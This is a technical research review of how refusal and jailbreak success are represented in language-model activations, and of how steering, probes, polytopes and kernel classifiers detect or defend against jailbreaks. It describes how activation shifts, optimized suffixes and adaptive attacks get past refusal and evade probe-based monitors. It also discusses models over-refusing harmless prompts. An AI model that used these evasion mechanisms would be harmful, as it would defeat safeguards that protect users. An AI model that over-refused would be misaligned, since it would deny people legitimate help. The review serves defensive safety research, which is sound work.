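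*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) gives two more reasons not to rely on standard refusal phrases. A reply can begin with an apology and then give harmful content, and a model can refuse without using any of them.

In one example, Gao and colleagues shifted Vicuna's activation for a harmful request by four distances. The model refused at 5 and agreed to help at 30. At 80 it declined again, but its sentence started with a comma, which suggests that the text was already starting to break down. At 100 it began a slide presentation on the topic. If all four shifts went in the same direction, the refusal region can't be convex, because a straight line that leaves a convex region never returns to it. If each shift had its own random direction, the region could still be convex.

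The increase with depth is also weak evidence that the refusal region expands. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so activations usually get longer with depth, and a shift of fixed length becomes smaller relative to them. Dividing the length of each shift by the average activation length at that layer would largely correct for this.

If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the refusal region just before the final normalization extends to infinity, so its boundary can't be closed. Normalization that only rescales an activation gives $h$ and $1000h$ the same result, so both lead to the same first token and the same reply.

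### Confining activations to a range

Gao and colleagues used the idea of a safety boundary to build a defence that limits how far the coordinates of an activation can stray from their average. It replaces a coordinate $x$ with

$$x' = \mu + \alpha \tanh\big(\beta (x - \mu)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean coordinate value at that layer, computed from 400 harmful prompts. The tanh function always lies between $-1$ and 1, so the new coordinate stays within $\alpha$ of the mean. An automatic search chose which layers and what share of the coordinates to change, along with $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In Vicuna-7B, the layers it chose included 5 and 12.

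Gao and colleagues intended the function to leave ordinary coordinates almost unchanged and pull only outliers toward the mean. Near the mean, however, it multiplies each deviation by about $\alpha\beta$, so small deviations stay almost unchanged only if $\alpha\beta$ is close to 1. The search started at $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which would halve small deviations too.

The defence worked well against most attacks. These are refusal rates for Vicuna-7B on the full AdvBench set:

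| Jailbreak method | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| GCG-Universal | 87.5% | 99.7% |
| GCG-Individual | 5.3% | 98.2% |
| PAIR | 28.2% | 91.5% |
| AdvPrompter | 82.1% | 97.7% |
| COLD-Suffix | 59.9% | 98.0% |
| AutoDAN | 2.5% | 20.8% |

The paper's headline average is more than 98%, but these seven rows average 86.5%, mainly because of AutoDAN. In Llama-2, which has had more safety training, the defence raised refusal rates to at least 92% against all four attacks Gao and colleagues tried. They suggest that models with less safety training have less clear boundaries.

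The AutoDAN results also pose a problem for the explanation. To check whether the defence moved jailbreaks back into the harmful region, Gao and colleagues measured how many jailbreak activations fell inside a ball that covered 80% of the harmful ones. Without the defence, fewer than 40% fell inside. With it, all of them did, for every attack, but Vicuna still refused only 21% of AutoDAN prompts, so an activation can be inside the ball without leading to a refusal.

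Results on benign prompts point to the same conclusion. Vicuna's replies to ordinary instructions scored an average of 3.33 out of 5 with the defence on and 3.28 without it. The model still answered them after the defence had restricted their activations to the permitted range, so that range includes activations that lead to compliance as well as refusal. The defence may work by removing unusual values that some jailbreaks introduce, rather than by returning activations to a region where the model always refuses.

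Even if the refusal region were a ball, jailbreaks would not be confined to isolated pockets, because the activations outside a convex region are all connected unless the region is a slab. A closed boundary creates such a pocket only if it surrounds activations that the model does not refuse, with refused activations outside it.

### Random shifts that lead to harmful answers

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the activations of several chat models and used a separate language model to judge whether each reply was harmful. They avoided the problem of broken text by counting incoherent replies as safe. The rate of harmful replies rose from zero without the shifts to between 1% and 13% with them, depending on the model and the prompt. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 2% to 27%.

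Korznikov and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations in 1,000 random directions on each of 100 harmful requests. Each shift was three quarters as long as the average activation. About 4.6% of these runs produced a harmful answer. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by less than 1%, so shifts of this size did not broadly impair the model.

Llama-3.1-8B also has 4,096 dimensions, so such a shift moves an activation by only about 1.2% of the average length along any fixed direction. If the boundary were flat, a crossing rate of 4.6% would mean it was about 2% of the average length away. The rate ranged from 0.1% for sexual content to 13% for fraud, which would correspond to flat boundaries 3.6% and 1.3% of the average length away. A roughly threefold difference in distance could therefore explain a 130-fold difference in crossing rate.

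These distances assume that all prompts on a topic are equally far from the boundary. They also refer to the shortest shift that works when added at every token, because Korznikov and colleagues applied their vectors that way. A simple further test would be to subtract each successful vector. If the boundary were flat, this would move the activation away from it, and the model would still refuse. If adding and subtracting the same vector both produced harmful answers, the refusal region could not be a half-space.

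A success rate of several per cent suggests that any pockets are larger than those in the old account of adversarial examples, which were so tiny that random sampling would rarely hit them.

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found that small shifts in hidden activations can trigger unsafe replies. The study measured how much less likely the model's original reply becomes after a shift. This measure doesn't depend on stock phrases, but a large drop could mean a harmful answer, a reworded refusal or nonsense. Fine-tuning models while perturbing their hidden layers made them more robust, which would make sense if training moved the border further from the refused activations. That could happen without changing the number of pieces on either side.

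### Refusal-escape directions

Random shifts don't depend on what the model represents about the request. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) asked in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* whether a small change to a harmful input can make the model more likely to answer while leaving its interpretation of the request unchanged. They call the directions of such changes refusal-escape directions, which are in the space of input embeddings, not middle-layer activations.

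Let $X$ be the matrix of a prompt's embeddings, and let $Y$ be a direction in the model's final hidden state that points from refusing towards answering. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the final state with respect to $X$, then $J^{*}Y$ is the change to the embeddings that moves the final state fastest along $Y$. (The star denotes the adjoint, which for ordinary vectors is the transpose.) Chen and colleagues assume that, for very small changes, the model's interpretation of harm depends only on a set of directions $\mathcal U(X)$. The refusal-escape direction is what remains after projecting those out:

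$$R_Y(X) = P_{\mathcal U(X)^{\perp}}\big(J^{*}Y\big)$$

For example, suppose an input has two coordinates, the model's harm estimate depends only on the first, and its tendency to answer is $-3x_1 + 4x_2$. This tendency increases fastest along $(-3, 4)$. Removing the component that affects the harm estimate leaves $(0, 4)$, a direction that makes an answer more likely without changing the harm estimate. If the tendency to answer were just $-3x_1$, removing that component would leave no escape direction.

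The boundary between refusing and answering is flat in this example, so refusal-escape directions can exist even when the refusal region has no folds, holes or separate pieces. Their existence implies only that refusal depends on something besides the model's interpretation of harm, which fits the evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

Chen and colleagues next trace where these directions come from. They carry the harm-related directions forwards through the model, giving a set $\mathcal U_t$ at each step $t$, and carry $Y$ backwards. At each step, they split the backward vector into a part $A_t$ inside $\mathcal U_t$ and a part $R_t$ perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts obey

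$$R_t = B_t + J_t^{*}R_{t+1}, \qquad B_t = P_{\mathcal U_t^{\perp}}\big(J_t^{*}A_{t+1}\big)$$

where $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives for one step. The term $B_t$ is "leakage", which arises when the harm-related part at one step no longer fits inside the harm-related directions at the step before. At the end of the model, $R_T$ is the part of $Y$ that the harm-related directions don't account for, which Chen and colleagues call the terminal source. Working back to the input, the escape direction equals the sum of all the leakage terms and the terminal source, each carried back through the earlier layers. They further divide the leakage between attention, MLPs, normalization and the connections that add each layer's output to the residual stream.

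The decomposition is an exact identity, so it would hold for any choice of $Y$ and $\mathcal U(X)$, even a poor one. It can help locate the sources of an escape direction, but it isn't evidence that the chosen directions capture harm and refusal.

The same framework implies a trade-off between safety and usefulness under certain assumptions. Unless special conditions hold, the contributions from normalization, residual connections and the terminal source are nonzero almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues assume that attention and the MLPs must therefore cancel these contributions on harmful inputs while also producing good answers to benign ones. They also assume that all the relevant functions are real-analytic on one connected set containing both kinds of input. Two such functions that agree on any small open region agree on the whole set, so cancelling the escape directions exactly on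 harmful inputs determines what attention and the MLPs do on benign inputs. If good answers to benign inputs require something different, no setting of the weights can do both.

A real-analytic function can't be exactly zero throughout one region and nonzero in the next, but it can be extremely close to zero. For example, $1/(1+e^{-50x})$ is below $10^{-21}$ whenever $x < -1$ and almost 1 whenever $x > 1$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reducing escape directions below some threshold may be enough in practice, and that they haven't proved that real models meet the theorem's condition. The theorem's assumption of a connected set of inputs concerns where the functions are smooth, and it doesn't imply that the refusal region is connected.

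### Straight paths from refusal to an answer

Chen and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using 100 pairs of prompts for each of five attacks. Each pair contained a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbroken version that it answered. They matched the tokens of the two prompts, filled the gaps with zero vectors, and moved the embeddings in a straight line from the first prompt to the second.

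Many of the paths reached a successful jailbreak in the first half, and some within the first 5%. The early successes were mostly in the two Qwen models, while Llama and Gemma typically switched 20% to 60% of the way along. This suggests that the border can be quite close to a refused prompt, at least in the direction of a known jailbreak.

Two details make the early successes less certain. The paths start from a prompt padded with zero vectors, which might already weaken refusal. The judge also counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, so incoherent text could count as a success.

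Along the paths, the escape direction accounted for nearly all of the model's local change from refusing towards answering. This is less surprising given that Chen and colleagues represented harm with only one direction. They took it from the model's tendency to refuse the original prompt, so the escape direction was zero there by construction. The harm direction had only zeros at the positions of the added tokens, so any effect of those tokens counted as unrelated to harm. Chen and colleagues present these as reference choices and call for independent measures of harmfulness.

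The embedding space is connected, so a path must exist from a refused prompt to an answered one. Finding such a path shows where it crosses the boundary between the refused and answered regions, but not whether either region is disconnected.

### Restoring refusal with a few changes

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) looked for a handful of changes to a model's activations, rather than moving all the embeddings together. Their method, LOCA, starts from a successful jailbreak and is designed to restore the refusal that the original request received. It changes one token's activation at a time, along one direction from a sparse autoencoder.

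LOCA first pairs each token of the jailbreak with a token of the original request, repeating or skipping tokens if their lengths differ. It then estimates the effect of replacing the jailbreak's coordinate along a direction $v$ with the original's:

$$d(i, v) = \big(\nabla_{h_i} \mathrm{KL} \cdot v\big)\,\big((h_i^{\text{original}} - h_i) \cdot v\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, and KL measures how far the model's prediction for the first output token is from the one it makes for the original request. LOCA makes the change with the lowest score, recomputes all the estimates and repeats.

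In Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal with an average of six to eight changes in the early layers. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. They averaged their estimates over all tokens and chose every change at the start, so they couldn't account for how one change affects the next. In the early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's request, while in the middle layers it more often chose the template tokens that follow it.

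Undoing one jailbreak took only two changes at layer 11, strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless questions about code. Kumar and Ahuja concluded that the jailbreak had suppressed the harmful-request feature and made the request look like a harmless coding task. They found other explanations much harder to interpret, especially in early layers.

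Their main measure counts refusal as restored when the first output token matches the original refusal's. They acknowledge that a reply with the same first token may still comply. They used a classifier to check complete replies for some of the Llama examples.

A few changes can still move an activation far, because each one can move it a long way along its direction. Even a very short route back to refusal would not show whether the activation was in a pocket or in a thin fold of the compliance region.

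An adapted version of LOCA could help tell the two apart. It would move a jailbroken activation gradually towards that of a benign prompt, instead of the refused original, and researchers would check whether the model gives coherent answers along the way.

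## Classifiers and polytopes fitted to activations

Researchers can also assume a shape for the boundary, fit it to labelled activations and test it on new ones. If a flat boundary predicts the new labels well, it is adequate for prompts like those in the test. The test gives little evidence about the regions between those prompts' activations. Most of these studies label activations by whether the prompt is harmful or an attack succeeded, not by whether the model refuses.

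### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. For an activation $h$, a linear probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and labels $h$ harmful if the result exceeds one half. Its decision boundary is therefore flat. A nonlinear probe replaces $w \cdot h + b$ with a small neural network, usually an MLP, so its boundary can be curved.

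Linear probes do well on familiar kinds of data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found them competitive with fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These probes used all of a model's layers together and did worse with fewer. Their boundary is flat in the combined space of all layers, so the result doesn't show that there is a flat boundary at any single layer.

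A probe can also score well by detecting something other than harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested for this using the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one (0.5 is chance). A mid-layer probe separated harmful prompts from benign ones with an AUC of 0.933, but it also separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.792. An early-layer probe separated the harmless collections better (0.866) than harmful prompts from benign ones (0.643).

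The mid-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. All 300 lay on the benign side of the probe's flat boundary, so evading it didn't require an isolated pocket of activation space.

### The Safety Polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, combined several flat boundaries. Their Safety Polytope first converts an activation $h$ into 16,384 features and then requires the features to satisfy $K$ linear constraints:

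$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + c), \qquad S = \{f : \phi_k \cdot f \le \xi_k \ \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, K\}$$

Each constraint defines a half-space, and the safe set $S$ is their intersection. Training chooses the constraints and the feature map together by minimizing

$$\sum_{i\ \text{safe}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\kappa + \phi_k \cdot f_i - \xi_k\big]_+ \;+ \sum_{i\ \text{unsafe}}\big[\kappa - \phi_{z(i)} \cdot f_i + \xi_{z(i)}\big]_+ \;+\; \lambda_f \sum_i \|f_i\|_1^2 + \lambda_\phi \|\phi\|^2$$

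where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. A safe example has to satisfy every constraint with a margin of $\kappa$. An unsafe example only has to violate one constraint, $z(i)$, by the same margin. A separate rule spreads the unsafe examples over different constraints, so that one doesn't end up with all of them. The last two terms favour sparse features and small constraint vectors.

Chen and colleagues recorded layer-20 activations while three models replied to adversarial requests, and labelled every token of an unsafe reply as unsafe. They trained each model's polytope on the three attacks that worked best against that model and tested it on nine. During testing, they moved any activation outside the safe set towards a nearby point inside it.

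| Model | Attack success without the polytope | With the polytope | Polytope's classification accuracy | MLP's classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 84.0% | 87.6% |

MMLU scores barely changed. Almost all the remaining successes against Qwen2 came from one adaptive attack, which still worked every time. The other eight attacks had an average success rate of 0.8%.

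The MLP in the table had about as many parameters as the polytope. It classified activations more accurately in all three models but was much worse at guiding steering. In Llama2, the GCG attack succeeded 27.1% of the time when the MLP guided steering and 0.4% when the polytope did. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good defence needs a better geometric model of the space, but a classifier can label activations correctly and still give poor directions for moving them. Classification accuracy is more direct evidence about the shape of the boundary, and it slightly favours the more flexible MLP. Steering also made Ministral's replies incoherent under many attacks, so some of the prevented attacks may have produced broken text instead of refusals.

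Much of the polytope's accuracy came from its first constraint. On BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled by type of harm, a polytope fitted to Ministral's activations classified 76.8% of examples correctly with one constraint and 82.5% with 40.

### From features back to activations

The safe set is convex in feature space because any intersection of half-spaces is convex. The unsafe set is everything outside the safe set, and it is connected unless the safe set is a slab between parallel constraints. Chen and colleagues built these properties into the classifier, so the properties aren't findings about the language model.

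Neither property has to hold in activation space, because the feature map is nonlinear. Suppose an activation is a single number $h$ with two features, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, which add up to $|h|$. A single constraint that this sum be at most 1, or at least 1, makes the safe region a half-plane in feature space. If the sum must be at most 1, the safe activations run from $-1$ to 1 and the unsafe ones form two pieces. If it must be at least 1, the safe activations form two pieces with the unsafe ones between them.

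A polytope can represent a separate pocket of safe activations if it is fitted to nonlinear features, but not if it is fitted directly to activations. The exception is when every entry of every $\phi_k$ is zero or positive. Each $\phi_k \cdot f$ is then a convex function of $h$, so the safe set is convex in activation space too. Training doesn't enforce this sign condition, but anyone with the trained weights could check it.

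Chen and colleagues also fitted polytopes without the feature map. Attacks on Ministral then succeeded 51.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.7% with the feature map. In Qwen2, the two versions worked about equally well. Perhaps no convex set fits Ministral's safe activations, or perhaps one does and the training or the steering failed to use it.

### Planes, cones and cylinders

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of constraints by using features from a sparse autoencoder and pointing the initial constraints at clusters of unsafe examples. In Qwen3.5-9B, two constraints worked best for 12 of the 14 BeaverTails categories, with accuracies of roughly 95% to 99%. In the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, classifiers that started from random constraints did best with 5 to 25.

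They regard this as suggestive evidence that safety boundaries have a simple linear description in the autoencoder's feature space. But two planes in that space can still correspond to a bent boundary in activation space.

They also replaced the planes with cones. A feature vector $f$ counts as unsafe if it lies inside any cone $k$, meaning that the angle between $f - a_k$ and the cone's axis is less than $\alpha_k$, where $a_k$ is the cone's tip. At $\alpha_k = 90°$ the cone becomes a half-space. The convex regions are now the individual unsafe cones rather than the safe set, which is everything outside them.

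Unlike a polytope, this model allows the unsafe set to be in several pieces in feature space, since two narrow cones that point away from each other may not meet. Two cones meet, at least far out, if the angle between their axes is less than $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$. The smallest angles that Uehara and colleagues report for individual categories are around 50 degrees, so two such cones would overlap even if their axes were perpendicular.

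A single classifier trained on all the categories reached an accuracy of 95.6% with cones and 94.0% with a polytope. The difference may have little to do with shape, because the polytope's constraint vectors had very unequal lengths, unlike the cones' axes. A version with cylinders reached 95.0%, although 27 of its 36 cylinders shrank to zero radius, leaving little more than pairs of parallel planes.

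These shapes make different assumptions about which side is convex and how many pieces the unsafe set can have, but their accuracies differ by only 1.6 percentage points, so we can't tell from accuracy on familiar data how many pieces the unsafe set has. The tests also included no jailbreaks, and the BeaverTails labels describe the text, not whether Qwen would refuse it.

### Attacks left out of training

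A harder test is to leave one kind of attack out of the training data and see whether the probe detects it. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, did this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. Their probes used the activation at the end of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Since all the requests were harmful, these probes come closer to describing the border of the compliance region than probes that separate harmful prompts from benign ones.

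On attack types that were in the training data, the probes were right at least 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% in the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and left each out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. Nonlinear probes had the same problem. All types of probe did consistently better on Ministral-8B than on the other models.

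Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. Small samples may also have weakened the results of the probes for Llama-3.2-3B, where the best attack worked on 14% of the 300 requests, leaving only 42 successes to train or test on. The best attack on Ministral worked on more than 90%, so its probes may have done better partly because they had more data.

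Probes that separate malicious prompts from benign ones have generalized better in newer studies. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and held out one dataset at a time. When tested this way in Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.912, down from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. An MLP did worse than the linear probe in Llama, with an AUC of 0.841.

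The averages combine very different detection rates. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the prompts in InjecAgent, a set of injection attacks on AI agents, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of the InjecAgent prompts.

Fomin also found that a linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations 89% of the time. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can score well in ordinary tests by recognizing the dataset. *False Sense of Security* (2025) similarly found that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data had learned trigger words and patterns of instruction, and failed to generalize.

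The token position matters too. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, computed a separate malicious direction for each source of attacks in Gemma-4-12B. At the end of the user's message, these directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. When David and Fomin appended a short instruction to classify the message and used the activation after the instruction, the similarity rose to 0.90. Naming the classes "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign" made little difference.

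One flat boundary can separate malicious prompts from benign ones even when the malicious directions are perpendicular, so the perpendicular directions don't establish that malicious prompts occupy separate regions. For example, if benign prompts are near $(0,0)$ and two kinds of attack are at $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, the two malicious directions are perpendicular, yet the line $x + y = 2$ separates both attacks from the benign prompts. Gemma may be similar. Without the added instruction, an average of the malicious directions from all but one source separated the remaining source from benign prompts with an AUC of only 0.74. A trained linear probe at the same position averaged about 0.92 on datasets it hadn't trained on.

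### Distance from known prompts

Another way to detect jailbreaks is to measure how unusual their activations are. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, did this in Llama-3-8B for suffixes they had optimized to evade JBShield, a defence that checks activations for signs of harm and of jailbreaking. They summarized each prompt by 15 numbers, the cosine similarities between its activations and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance from this summary $f$ to a group of known prompts:

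$$d = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix. In one dimension, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. Each prompt's score was its distance to the closer of the harmless and harmful groups. The median score was 2.7 for both harmless and harmful prompts, and 7.1 for prompts with the optimized suffixes.

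This puts the suffixed prompts well outside both groups, but it doesn't show that they lie in a separate region. Suppose the two groups are centred at $-1$ and 1 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 0.14. A point at 0 is then about 7.1 standard deviations from both, even though it lies directly between them. At layer 18, the suffixed prompts tended to lie between the groups, with cosines near zero. At layer 32, they were closer to the harmful prompts.

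The unusual scores are also partly a result of how Derya and Sunar made the suffixes. They optimized most of the suffixes to change how the activation aligned with the refusal direction at layer 18 or 32, and both layers contribute to the 15 numbers. These numbers also leave out most of activation space, so two distant activations can have the same values.

Not all jailbreaks lie far from known prompts. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the method caught all 164 prompts with the optimized suffixes and every prompt from five standard attacks, but only 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts. PAIR rewrites requests in fluent language, and its prompts lay close to the harmless group.

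### Kernel classifiers

Kernel methods can fit a boundary of almost any shape, including one with several islands. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, applied one to pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar topics and wording. The classifier compares a new activation $u$ with each training activation $v$ using

$$K_M(u, v) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(u-v)^{\top} M (u-v)}\Big)$$

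and adds up these similarities with fitted weights to get a score $f(u)$. The smaller $L$ is, the faster the similarity fades with distance and the more easily the classifier can form islands. After each fit, the algorithm moves $M$ towards the average of $\nabla f\, \nabla f^{\top}$ over the training activations. This stretches distances along the directions in which the score changes fastest, and the algorithm then fits the weights again.

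The matrix $M$ gives a rough check for flatness. If the score depended only on $w \cdot h$, every gradient would point along $w$, and $M$ would have only one nonzero eigenvalue. Several large eigenvalues would suggest the score depends on more than one direction.

Winninger found that larger models needed several of these directions. Removing one from Qwen3 8B led to harmful answers for 20% of requests, and removing three or five raised this to 62% and 73%, respectively. In the older Qwen2.5 7B, removing one direction led to harmful answers for 77%. But in Qwen3 8B, only the main direction clearly induced refusal when added. Another did so for some prompts and then quickly produced nonsense, and the rest had little or no effect. Winninger couldn't tell whether these results came from an implementation mistake or from the true shape of the refusal subspace.

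If a fitted classifier or polytope showed an isolated region, that would also be weak evidence of a separate region in the language model, because the gap around it may only reflect a lack of training examples there.

### Why a probe fails on a new attack

A probe can fail on a new attack for at least three reasons, and only one of them involves a separate component. In each of these examples, the model answers some attacks and refuses others:

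- **Curved border.** The model answers when $y > x^2$, and all the training attacks have $x$ near 0, where a flat boundary at $y = 0.1$ works well. A new attack has $x = 2$, with refusals at $y = 3$ and answers at $y = 5$. The probe predicts answers for all of them, although the compliance region is in one piece.
- **Separate component.** The model answers when $y > 1$ or $y < -1$, and the training attacks reach only the upper region. A new attack gets answers at $y = -2$, and the probe predicts refusals.
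- **Shifted data.** The model answers whenever $y > 0$, but in the training data every successful attack also has $z = 1$ and every failed one has $z = -1$, perhaps because of its wording. If the new attack reverses this pattern, a probe that relies mainly on $z$ gets nearly everything wrong.

A misplaced threshold alone would not explain Kirch and colleagues' worst results. In a test with equal numbers of successful and failed attacks, a probe that gives every prompt the same label is right half the time. If accuracy is well below half on a large enough sample, successful attacks must tend to score lower than failed ones.

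Researchers could separate the three explanations by adding the new attack to the training data and then running the model between activations:

| Explanation | Retrained linear probe | Retrained nonlinear probe | Path of answers from the new jailbreaks to known ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted data, flat border | accurate | accurate | exists |
| Curved border, one region | may fail | accurate | exists |
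| Separate component | may fail | accurate | does not exist |

A flexible classifier can't learn how the border curves where it has no training examples, so a nonlinear probe's failure on an attack it wasn't trained on isn't evidence against a curved border.

For malicious prompts, the evidence mostly favours shifted data. Fomin's linear probe reached 0.996 when every dataset was represented in training, so a flat boundary can separate nearly all the malicious prompts from the benign ones. The probe may have relied partly on recognizing datasets, but it also did well on some datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. On the four of these with official test sets, its accuracy was 94.5% to 97.9% on three and 80.2% on the other.

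The explanation is less clear for jailbreak success. Kirch and colleagues' probes made a fair number of errors even on attack types from their training data. These errors could be due to a curved border, separate components or too few examples. The best test would again be to search for a path, this time between the activations of different successful attacks.

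## Whether jailbreaks reach gaps left by safety training

Probes often fail on attacks unlike the ones in their training data, and safety training may fail for the same reason. On this view, developers teach a model to refuse a limited sample of harmful requests, and jailbreaks work because they don't resemble that sample. This is a common reason to expect gaps in the refusal region, but requests missing from the training sample don't necessarily correspond to a pocket in activation space.

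### The coverage argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Safety training includes only some of the harmful requests that a model could receive.
2. The model learns to refuse only requests that resemble the ones in training.
3. A jailbreak turns a harmful request into a prompt that doesn't resemble them.
4. The model can still understand and answer that prompt.

The best-known version of the argument is "mismatched generalization", from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). A model learns from far more varied text in pretraining than in safety training, so it has abilities that safety training never covers. The paper also proposes an alternative explanation, "competing objectives". Developers train models to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, as well as to refuse, and a prompt can make these aims conflict.

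Attacks based on the two ideas worked on all 32 requests in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The companies had used such examples to inform safety training, so the training probably covered the topics but not the form of the prompts. But Wei and colleagues had to infer from the models' behavior what the safety data left out.

Competing objectives could produce jailbreaks even if safety training left no gaps. Suppose $x$ measures how harmful a request seems, $y$ measures the pressure to comply, and the model refuses when $x - y \ge 1$. It refuses a plain harmful request at $(3,0)$ but answers the same request under more pressure at $(3,3)$. The border between refusing and answering is a straight line, and each region is connected.

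*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining attack techniques that a model resists individually. Such combinations could succeed even if the refusal region has a flat border. For example, if a refused activation is 3 units from the border and each technique moves it 2 units closer, it takes both techniques to cross.

### Why a gap need not be a pocket

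Suppose all four premises hold, and a model refuses exactly those activations within a fixed distance of a training example. The refusal region is then a collection of balls. If the balls don't touch, the refusal region is in separate pieces, and the activations around them form one connected compliance region. Taken literally, the coverage argument therefore predicts the reverse of a connected refusal region with pockets of compliance.

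Balls can enclose a gap only if they overlap and surround it. Three discs can do this in the plane, and in $d$ dimensions it takes at least $d+1$ balls. This is because the centres of $d$ balls always lie on a common flat surface, and moving straight away from that surface increases the distance to every centre. Any point outside the balls therefore has a path to infinity that never enters one. In 4,096 dimensions, enclosing a gap would take at least 4,097 balls. A safety dataset can easily have that many examples, but they would have to surround the gap on every side.

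### How far refusal spreads

The second premise is the weakest, because models often refuse harmless prompts that share only a topic or a few words with the harmful ones they trained on. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), models trained to refuse requests for political advocacy or persuasion also refused some harmless requests, such as those for a factual explanation of the same event or institution. Adding matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to the training data greatly reduced these mistaken refusals, while the refusal rate for the targeted requests stayed high.

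Particular words can also trigger mistaken refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes many mistaken refusals to harmless features of harmful training prompts. For example, "inject", "drop" and "execute" can signal danger in one context and be ordinary database terms in another. A model that has learned to refuse such words will refuse some harmless prompts whose meaning is far from any harmful request, and might fail to refuse a harmful prompt that avoids them.

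Models can also learn quickly to refuse harmful prompts they were not trained on. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful prompts paired with one fixed refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. Within about 100 training steps, the models gave almost exactly that refusal to new harmful prompts. They learned a fixed reply unrelated to refusal just as fast, so the speed may come from training on the same reply repeatedly rather than from any understanding of harm. The new prompts also came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so this is a weak test of how refusal generalizes to unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

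Refusal therefore seems to extend far from the training examples in some directions and very little in others. A flat border could produce this pattern. If a model refuses whenever $w \cdot h \ge b$, it will refuse any activation on that side of the border, however far it is from the training examples, but it will answer a harmful request close to a training example if the request lies just across the border.

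### What safety training does to activations

Researchers seldom know exactly what a chat model's safety data contained, so Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small transformers on an artificial language. Each input named operations and gave some text to apply them to. Whether the input counted as unsafe depended on the combination of operations and text, much as "design" is harmless with "a bicycle" but not with "a bomb". Safety training taught the networks to output a special token for unsafe inputs.

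To imitate mismatched generalization, researchers left some operations out of safety training, although each did exactly the same thing as an included one. Attacks that used the omitted operations were among the stronger ones. The argument that jailbreaks reach gaps left by safety training can therefore hold when the gap in the data is known.

Jain and colleagues then compared each activation $a$ with the average unsafe activation $\mu_U$ and the average safe one $\mu_S$:

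$$\tau = \|a - \mu_U\| - \|a - \mu_S\|$$

A positive score $\tau$ means that the activation is closer to the safe average than to the unsafe one. Safety training separated the activations of safe and unsafe inputs, and successful jailbreaks, especially the stronger attacks, scored more like safe inputs. This suggests that the jailbreaks lay near inputs that the model normally answers, but $\tau$ isn't enough to establish that. If the unsafe average is at $-1$ on a line and the safe average is at 1, the safe average scores 2, but a point at 50 also scores 2 even though it is far from both.

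Some activations in this comparison also came from positions after the network had begun its output, so jailbreaks may have looked safe partly because the network was already answering. A separate measurement at the last input token avoids this problem. There, the change that safety training made to the network's weights strongly affected unsafe inputs but had little effect on safe inputs or jailbreaks.

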